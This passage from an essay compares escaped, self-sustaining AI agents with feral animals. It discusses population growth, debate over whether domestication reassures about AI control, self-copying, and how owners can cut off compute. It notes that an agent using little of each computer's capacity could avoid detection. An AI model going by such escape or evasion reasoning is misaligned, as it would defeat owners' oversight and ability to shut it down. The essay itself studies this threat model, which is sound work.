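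The equation also tracks the average outcome, which is misleading if the whole group succeeds or fails together. With κ at 2, μ at 0.2 and a success rate of 15%, a successful attempt multiplies the group's size by 2.8 and a failed one by 0.8. The average size grows by 10% per attempt because a few lucky groups grow a lot, but a typical group shrinks. A typical group grows only if the success rate exceeds about 18%, rather than the 10% the equation gives, so the critical sizes in the table are too low for groups like this.

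### Where the comparison with animals fails

No AI system descends from one that obtained its own power and hardware, so an escaped system could not recover that ability from its ancestry. Farm pigs, by contrast, still root for food because their ancestors fed themselves, and Australia's rabbits gained wild genes from wild relatives. A commenter on Boudry's essay inferred that feral AI would keep much of its docility, as feral dogs keep many domestic traits. Feral ferrets fit this idea, but feral cocks and guppies became warier.

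Müller, Steels and Szathmáry doubt that domestication offers any reassurance about AI. They argue that breeders selected for traits such as coat colour, which do not affect control, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which may weaken it. This understates how much farmers also bred animals for tameness. Boudry replies that chess programs became far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. But chess programs only play chess, so they are weak evidence about agents that can spend money and run other software.

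AI systems can also copy themselves exactly. A ewe needs a ram, and her lambs inherit a mixture of genes and have to learn where to find water. A copied AI system starts with everything stored in the original, so one founder is enough and inbreeding is impossible. But exact copies have the same weaknesses, so a software fix that stopped one would probably stop them all, whereas a varied flock may include a few animals that survive a threat that kills the others.

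AI systems could also improve without waiting for selection. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where one of the three researchers behind the breeder and ecosystem scenarios works, points out that AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design. A helpful gene variant can take dozens of generations to spread through a flock, but a programmer, or an AI system that writes code, could put an equivalent change into every new copy at once. Such changes might therefore rescue a declining AI population much faster than selection could rescue a flock of sheep.

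People can redesign their defences just as quickly. But incomplete control favours the versions that are best at evading it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this warning from Müller and his co-authors but expects attackers and defenders to keep competing, with neither side winning permanently.

The owners of the computers can also cut off the supply, which nobody could do with the grass on Santa Cruz Island. A company can disconnect a server or cancel a stolen password within minutes. This raises μ in Crawley and Tanaka's equation. Cutting off agents on a large scale is harder because the same computers also serve people. Shutting them all down to stop a few agents would be like abandoning the rice fields to get rid of weedy rice. Owners also have to notice the agents first, and an agent that used only a little of each computer's capacity could be hard to find.
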